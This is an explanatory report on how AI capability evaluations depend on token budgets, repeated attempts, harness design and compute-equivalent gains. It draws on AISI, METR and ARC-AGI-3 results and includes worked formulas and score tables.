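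For TerminalBench, the post's starting point is probably closer to normal practice. The usual range comes from time limits of 10 minutes to 3.3 hours per task, but the median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks belong near the bottom of the range. Readers often can't tell what token budget a published score used. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 gave no token limit.

Larger budgets also helped in cybersecurity. All ten models were still improving on the hacking exercises at 50 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

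A steady gain per doubling means each further point takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If its success rate plotted against tokens on a log scale is a straight line, it gains about 5 points per doubling, so reaching 40% would take nearly 200 million tokens.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts produce 2 successes for $40 at a small budget, 15 for $150 at a medium one, and 24 for $600 at a large one. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and $25. The medium budget is best for someone who wants many cheap successes, but a safety evaluator who stopped there would miss the nine successes that needed more tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10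 and the most expensive less than $60, so a determined attacker could easily afford a large budget.

HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, was the clearest exception. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. But the curve might also be flat because of how the answers were marked or because the harness doesn't suit the task.

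### What newer models do with a large budget

A new model can score higher than an old one by solving tasks that the old one couldn't, by solving the same tasks more consistently, or by using fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured each separately:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of its independent attempts.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach.
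- Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

They estimated how each changed with the model's release date, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
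| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability, since efficiency improved less consistently. The token figures could understate progress because newer models reach harder tasks, which may need more tokens. When they used only tasks that every model could solve, the results were broadly similar, with about 60% fewer tokens used on the hacking exercises.

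These gains make comparisons at a small token budget misleading. With a cap of 2 million tokens, a new model that needs 20 million to solve a task gets the same score on it as an old model that could never solve it. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Repeated answers and oracle feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The average gain from the first submission to the best result was 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

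Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks. On TerminalBench, though, it helped models improve sooner: they achieved 90% of their total gain within 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without.

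Most runs ended before using all their tokens. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept repeating the same answer. A flat curve may therefore mean that the model had stopped producing new answers under this harness. Someone who suggested a different approach might get a higher score with the same token budget.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

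An evaluator can also divide a budget among several independent attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the unbiased estimate, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts succeed. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 53%. For five attempts, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 92%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ gives 51% and 83%, and its estimates are too low on average.

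The evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both succeed on 50% of attempts, but pass@10 is 50% for the first model and 99.9% for the second.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens, so each short attempt had a tenth of the budget.

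| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |

Splitting the token budget into short attempts works well when a task takes little time and a fresh start may produce a different answer, but badly when the model needs a long stretch of work to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

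The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. An answer passed if it scored at least 0.38, and the differences between the judge model's marks and those of stronger judges had a standard deviation of 0.24. Pass@10 needs only one of ten answers to be marked too high, so errors in the two directions don't cancel out as they would in an average, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do. If every answer deserved 0.30 and the errors were independent and normally distributed, one answer would pass 37% of the time, and at least one of ten would pass 99% of the time. Real errors partly repeat from one answer to the next, so the true effect is smaller. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so marking errors can explain very little of the gain there.

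Both pass@k and oracle feedback assume that there is a way to recognise a correct answer. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, and a programmer can run tests, but someone who asks a medical question ten times usually cannot check the answers. If a model is right on 30% of attempts, pass@10 is 97%, but a user who picks one of the ten answers at random is right only 30% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only when that answer is correct. METR cites work by Bradley Brown and colleagues in which majority voting stopped improving after several hundred samples, although the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising. Evaluators should therefore use pass@k to estimate what people can achieve only when those people could check the answers themselves.

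### Longer tasks need more tokens

A test with a fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, over 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. Those figures are best treated as very rough, since they rise faster than the fitted exponents imply. The sample also leaves out tasks that no agent has solved, some of which may need even more tokens.

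Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing spending more tokens on the same task with spending more tokens because the task is larger. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long, its cost relative to human labour hasn't changed. A success that took 50 million tokens may therefore still be cheap compared with paying a person to do the same work.

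The relationship matters for time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which it succeeds with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit estimates it. METR runs a model six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and for whether the token budget was sufficient, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One form of the curve is:

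P(success) = σ(b · log₂(H / h))

Here h is the time a human takes to do the task, H is the 50% time horizon, b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function used earlier. If H is 4 hours and b is 0.7, the model has a σ(1.4) ≈ 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour.

The token budget used to matter less for time horizons. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that most models' performance clearly levelled off far below their token limits. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, the budget now makes a large difference. The most capable recent models have an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million.

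A simplified example shows how a cap can produce such a gap. If an agent needs at least 2 million tokens for each hour of human work, a cap of 2.5 million rules out every task longer than 75 minutes, however capable the agent is. But the models AISI tested must also have failed some longer tasks for other reasons. With an exponent of 1.0 or less, a budget 20 times larger covers tasks at least 20 times longer, yet the horizon grew only sevenfold.

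The token budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if time horizons doubled every 4 months, a 60% steeper trend would mean they doubled every 2.5 months.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains why AISI still used the 2.5-million-token cap for its regular estimates. The cap makes models from different years comparable and keeps them from solving nearly every task. Without some failures, a logistic curve can't show where success starts to fall. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six hacking tasks that take people eight hours or more, and removing the cap raised that to all six. The longest task in the suite takes people 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR similarly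 says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its own tasks.

### Scaling beyond the budgets used in training

Extra tokens may help only up to the amount a model used in training. Reasoning models learn by practising on tasks, and developers limit the compute each attempt can use. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes gains within that limit from gains beyond it, and calls the latter compute extrapolation. For example, a model that used at most 100,000 tokens per task in training shows no compute extrapolation if it stops improving at 100,000 tokens in a test, and a great deal if it is still improving at 10 million.

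Because one unusually long training task could distort the definition, Tillman uses a percentile. N is the compute per task below which the model did 99% of its training, measured by total compute. Two numbers then describe what happens at larger budgets. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares actual performance with the curve f fitted to budgets below N:

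performance at x = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)], for x > N

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and has been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase. At 100 times N, the fitted curve predicts 70%. If the model actually scores 60%, p is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 showed little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to achieve it only in the last year, perhaps only in some domains. The timing fits AISI's observation that many models used to level off quickly on hacking tasks, while models from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. This is weak support for Tillman's view, because outsiders don't know N for these models and the newer ones may have trained on longer tasks.

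*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance eventually levelled off as the token budget increased for models from every release period it examined, but that the largest budget that still improved performance grew over time. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a budget large enough for last year's models is large enough for this year's. A curve measured at small budgets may also level off at larger ones, so extending it in a straight line could overestimate the score at a large budget.

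### Predicting expensive scores from cheap runs

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators want to predict their results from short ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) studied how the chance of success on individual tasks changes with the token budget. On a log scale, the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies little from run to run, so its chance of success rises fairly steeply around a typical amount. Many such rises at different budgets can combine into a smooth overall curve. If the typical amounts are spread evenly on a log scale, that curve is close to a straight line on the same scale.

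This also explains why several short attempts can't always replace a long one. Suppose a model's successful runs on a task all take between 6 and 10 million tokens. Ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail, but a single attempt of 10 million can succeed.

The full evaluation in that study allowed 50 million tokens for each of five runs on 107 tasks, or up to 26.75 billion tokens per model. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using statistical fits to only 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens. Those runs used at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the full allowance. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and they conclude that evaluators still need large token budgets. When a run stops at 1 million tokens, it is hard to tell whether the model would have solved the task at 8 million or never.

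Evaluators can also save money by stopping runs whose outcome is already clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained classifiers on past trajectories from other agents to predict whether a run would succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, another test of software repairs, the method stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. This reduced token use by about 30% and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. But the classifiers learn from runs with particular limits, so they can predict how a run will end under similar limits but not how it would end with ten times the budget.

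AISI is developing its own methods for forecasting high-budget scores. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget increases. Until forecasts are reliable, an evaluator can rank models with low-budget runs and use most of the tokens on the longest tasks, where a low cap is most likely to stop a model before it succeeds.

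## How much does the software around the model change the result?

Two evaluators can give a model the same tasks and the same token budget and still get very different scores, because the harness, the software around the model, determines what text makes up those tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, scored 13% on 25 puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under one harness, 38% under another and 95% under a third. The benchmark's owners now publish separate scores for two harnesses, after a public dispute about how to run it.

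### What a harness controls

A model with fixed weights can use information from earlier steps only if the harness includes it in the input. For example, an agent on its hundredth step has only the harness's record of the first ninety-nine.

A harness can either return a model's private reasoning to the model at the next step or discard it. Suppose a model playing an unfamiliar game works out at move 12 that a blue square is a door and a yellow square is its key, but its visible reply is only "move left". If the harness keeps the replies and discards the reasoning, at move 13 the model sees its earlier moves but not the rule, and has to work it out again.

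A long history eventually exceeds the model's context window. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages, so the model loses its first observations. Compaction, which AISI also used in its study of token budgets, replaces those messages with a summary. The summary may leave out something important, but it can preserve a rule that the model learned early in the run.

The harness also determines which tools the model has and when a run stops. A model that can run code can test a theory about a puzzle with a simulation, while a model without tools has to test it in its reasoning.

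### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of a few keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on earlier ones. ARC Prize tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

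Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 for testing commercial models (the semi-private set) and another 55 for a competition. The official leaderboard uses only the semi-private set.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with a person. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for a completed level:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

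Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. An unfinished level scores 0. A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a five-level game. It matches the human action count on levels 1 and 3 but takes twice as many actions on level 2, so its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0 and 0. The game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15 = 30%. Faster play on those three levels could have raised the score to at most 6/15, or 40%.

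A score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The value of h excludes everyone who failed to complete the level, and some games were too hard for most of the people who tried them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35.

Squaring the ratio makes the score very sensitive to the harness. If poor memory makes a model take twice as many actions to complete a level, the model loses three quarters of its score for that level. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, but completing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

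### Reasoning that the harness threw away

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The official setup gave every model the same short instruction and no tools, and carried each visible reply forward to the next turn. This setup is itself a harness because its code selects what a model will see next, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes it as testing without one.

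ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then examined 160 recordings and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. It attributed the failures to the models. They identified what an action did but not the rule behind it, mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and completed levels without learning anything they could use on the next. GPT-5.5 often stated the right idea and then went back to other theories. A model might well behave this way if it had no access to its own earlier reasoning.

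This analysis prompted OpenAI to look at the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the history could hold at most 42 grids. One late level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of that level before the model finished it.

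OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch.

The gain from the harness was therefore 25 points. Subtracting Sol's official score of 7.8% would give 30.5 points, but that score comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the official leaderboard, but those two scores differ in both the games and the harness.

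It isn't clear whether the public or private games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize states in its current testing policy that the public ones are harder. Sol's two scores under the official harness are consistent with the private games being harder.

Saying the score "tripled" may also overstate how much Sol's play changed. If Sol had completed the same levels in both runs, it could have nearly tripled its score by becoming about 1.7 times as efficient (√(38.3/13.3)). But it also got further in some games, and in one it completed all six levels, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

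### Two official scores for one model

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed. He said general settings are acceptable if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different developers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this tolerable if ARC Prize clearly reports the settings and the cost. According to The Decoder, it was also unclear whether the official harness had treated developers equally, since ARC Prize may have accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's.

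ARC Prize's policy now allows two harnesses and requires a label on each result. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, such as retained reasoning and compaction. Tools such as code execution stay off unless ARC Prize declares otherwise. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

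GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how much the choice can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the semi-private scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
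| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best for each harness, and they come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points, so adding a fixed amount to a score can't correct for the harness. Extra reasoning generally helped much more under the Standard harness. This may be because a model that has to rebuild its understanding at every move benefits from more time to do it, though the adapter scores also had almost no room to rise.

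The bottom row is harder to explain. If that setting turns reasoning off, there was no reasoning to retain, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from something else in the adapter, such as the way it handles long histories. The table compares two combinations of settings, so it can't show how much each setting contributed.

Runs with the adapter also cost less at every level of effort. On games that both harnesses solved, runs with the adapter used 49% fewer tokens overall and were about 3.7 times as fast. All twelve runs in the table cost more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's policy allows for a semi-private run.

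OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% score, and news coverage compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, so the new model accounts for about 55 points of the apparent improvement and the change of harness for the other 37.

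### A common harness or each model's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as allowing a like-for-like comparison of models, and believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. A common harness also prevents developers from raising their model's score by writing better software around it.

A common harness can still suit some models better than others, just as a common prompt can. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that discards it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model that has learned to keep good written notes will cope better with this. Astra managed partly by inventing a compact notation that used a few characters to record where a control was and what it did. Such note-taking is a useful ability, but a low score could reflect poor notes as much as poor reasoning about the games.

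The comparison with people also only partly supports the Standard harness. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, which is a good reason to withhold those tools from a model. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a harness that retains a model's reasoning seems closer to the human test than one that discards it.

OpenAI recommends comparing models under the settings that best match real use in its own products. It has an obvious interest in this advice, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra confirm that such settings can make a very large difference. However, the score then reflects both the model and the developer's software. If a developer manages context badly, its model will look worse, and a customer who uses the model through different software may get a different result.

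Later results show that models can rank differently under the two harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives Standard scores for three newer models and adapter scores for two of them. The remaining score, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. It was presumably the adapter, since the score is much higher than the model's Standard score.

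| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not labelled) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads by 11 points in the Standard column, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2 in the adapter column. The adapter scores are too close to 100% to separate the models, while the Standard scores span 31 points. The Standard column is therefore more useful for comparing models, though note-taking affects its scores.

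An evaluator estimating the prompted ceiling should use the higher score for each model. An evaluator who had only the Standard result would have left an elicitation gap of at least 37 points for GPT-6 Astra.

Gaps this large may be unusual. In Starace's tests of general-assistant tasks, described earlier, scores differed by up to 28 points between harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 probably depends more on memory than most benchmarks, because everything the model knows about a game comes from its own earlier moves. A coding agent that loses its earlier reasoning can still read the program it has been editing and run the tests again, so discarding old reasoning should usually do less damage in coding tasks.

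### General settings and benchmark-specific engineering

Chollet distinguishes general settings from custom harnesses to keep human problem-solving out of the model's score. In an extreme case, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves recorded from people. A subtler harness might contain no answers but include strategies its designers developed after studying the games.

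ARC Prize tested how well such engineering carries over to new games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without one of these harnesses and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that specially engineered harnesses are a poor way to measure progress towards general intelligence, because gains on familiar games don't carry over reliably to unfamiliar ones.

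The TR87 result also shows that the earlier 0% greatly understated what Opus 4.6 could do with outside help. The BP35 result is less informative, because a second failure can't rule out success with a third harness.

A later harness, Schema, produced much larger gains across the public set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe it as making a model work like a physicist. The model does the following:

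1. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change the grid.
3. It checks the program against the history of the game and revises it when a prediction fails.
4. It uses the program to plan its next moves.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the same 25 games, compared with 38.3% for OpenAI's two settings and 13.3% for the official harness. Zeng and colleagues ran each game at the second-highest level of reasoning effort, reran any that scored below 80 at the highest level, and kept the better score. Keeping the better of two runs favours lucky results, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 57 points. A bigger concern is that the games were public while the harness was being developed. If the designers tuned it on those games, the score isn't a proper lower bound for performance on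 new games.

Under Chollet's rule, Schema doesn't belong in the official comparison. It still matters to an evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve, because such a user can build a harness for one kind of task. To find out, the evaluator would need to run Schema on games its designers had never seen.

The line between the two kinds of engineering also moves over time. ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code, and the model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what had happened. Schema's designers had imposed a similar procedure on earlier models. *ARC-AGI-3* expects the most general ideas to move from outside harnesses into the models that developers sell, as happened when chain-of-thought prompting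 led to OpenAI's o1. Evaluators therefore need to review a standard harness as products change, because a feature that counts as special engineering may later become an ordinary setting.

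## How can gains from different techniques be put on one scale?

Worked examples raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points, and a harness that kept the model's reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points. The figures are close, but they don't show that the two techniques improved the models by similar amounts. To compare techniques, or to judge whether better elicitation matters as much as a new model, an evaluator needs a unit that means roughly the same thing on every benchmark.

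### Why ten points aren't always worth the same

The value of a percentage point depends on where a model starts and on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, captured both effects in a formula that they fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function used earlier. The slope α is high when the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of the others.

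Rearranging the formula shows that a rise from p to p* corresponds to a capability gain of [logit(p*) − logit(p)]/α, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If α is 1, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to a gain of 0.41 units, and a rise from 85% to 95% to 1.21. If α is 2, both gains halve. In these examples, a ten-point rise therefore represents between 0.2 and 1.2 units of capability.

### Training compute as a common unit

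More training compute improves a model on most benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues proposed measuring other improvements against it. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of a technique is how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. The training should make the best possible use of C.
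2. Measure the score p* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model would score p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 needs a scaling curve, which shows how the score rises with training compute. Suppose three models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations score 30%, 50% and 70%, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. A new prompt raises the middle model's score from 50% to 60%. That is halfway between the middle and largest models' original scores, so C′ is 10²³·⁵ and the CEG is 10⁰·⁵, or about 3.2.

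On another benchmark, the same models score 45%, 50% and 55%, and the prompt again raises the middle one from 50% to 60%. Matching that gain would take two tenfold increases in training compute, so the CEG is 100. The CEG is high because extra training raises this score so little, and the prompt may be no more useful here than on the first benchmark. The figure also depends on extending the curve to 10²⁵ operations, beyond any model in the data.

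### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, without running new experiments, for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train (175/6.7). The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of few-shot prompting on SuperGLUE was therefore above 26. On two other tests, it was about 2.

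| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, lower elsewhere | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 |
| Toolformer (fine-tuned to use a calculator, search and other tools) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 1 |
| LATS (a harness that searches over possible actions) | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 |
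| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 |

A model with 26 times the parameters takes about 26 times as much compute to run per token. A small model given a long list of examples takes less compute to train, but it may not take any less to use, because it has to process the extra tokens in the prompt.

Most of the techniques in the survey had a CEG above 5. A "more than" sign marks a lower bound for one benchmark, but a technique's typical gain may be lower, because Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest figure they found for each benchmark and researchers tend to publish results that make their methods look good.

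The CEG estimated for chain of thought depends heavily on the choice of data. The estimate above 9 came from PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. This made scaling up look less effective than it should have, so the CEG came out too high. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with results from a family of Anthropic models on eight mostly non-mathematical datasets. On seven of them, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, AQuA, it was 0.05, which would mean that asking for reasoning was equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. That figure is meaningless because the larger model scored below the smaller one on AQuA, which made the fitted curve slope downwards.

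Fitted curves can also overestimate gains. Minerva is a version of PaLM with extra training on scientific papers. On a mathematics benchmark, one fit gave a CEG of 1.2 million for that training combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues call some of their own estimates implausibly high.

### Narrow gains, combinations and larger models

A calculator with a CEG of 20 on arithmetic isn't as useful as 20 times more training, which would also improve the model on many other tasks. The CEG doesn't exist for some agent tasks. If no model can synthesise a chemical without software connecting it to the laboratory equipment, no value of C′ will match the score with that software.

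Only a larger model may be able to match the gain from some harnesses. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models trained to imitate a harness performed worse than the harness when they were the same size as the model inside it. Using a larger model, allowing longer reasoning or imitating a simpler harness could narrow or close the gap.

Multiplying the CEGs of several techniques can overstate their combined effect. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had too little data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tested it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using changes to how small models are built and trained. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement.

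Elicitation seems to show diminishing returns as well. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) had models improve harnesses for GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks. The average normalised gain was 0.310 when the starting harness was empty and scored zero, 0.163 when it scored 0.475, and 0.023 when it scored 0.596. A CEG measured against a bare model can therefore greatly overstate what the same technique would add to a good setup.

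The CEG can also change with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. Transformers were 7.9 times more efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at reaching a more demanding one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past advances helped more at large scales, but suggests that developers may have looked for such methods because they were increasing their compute. Whatever the reason, a CEG measured on a small model is a poor guide to the CEG at a much larger scale. These results concern training, but the benefit of chain of thought also depended on scale in 2022, when it helped large models but not small ones.

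Eli and Joel, writing for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how the CEG of available techniques grows over time. They concluded that there was too little data and that experiments on how well techniques combine would be the most useful next step.

### Elicitation measured in model generations

An evaluator can avoid scaling curves by comparing a gain with the step between two well-known models. METR did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It used 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, faulty servers to repair, hard science questions and rough numerical estimates. Agents could use 500,000 tokens per task, and their success rates had levelled off by then. METR built four versions of its harness:

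- "Basic" read the model's actions from plain text and could run commands and Python code.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- "All tools" added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images.
- "All tools + RM" generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

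| Version of GPT-4 | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Basic, with an example of an agent at work | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 release | All tools + RM | 38% ± 6 |

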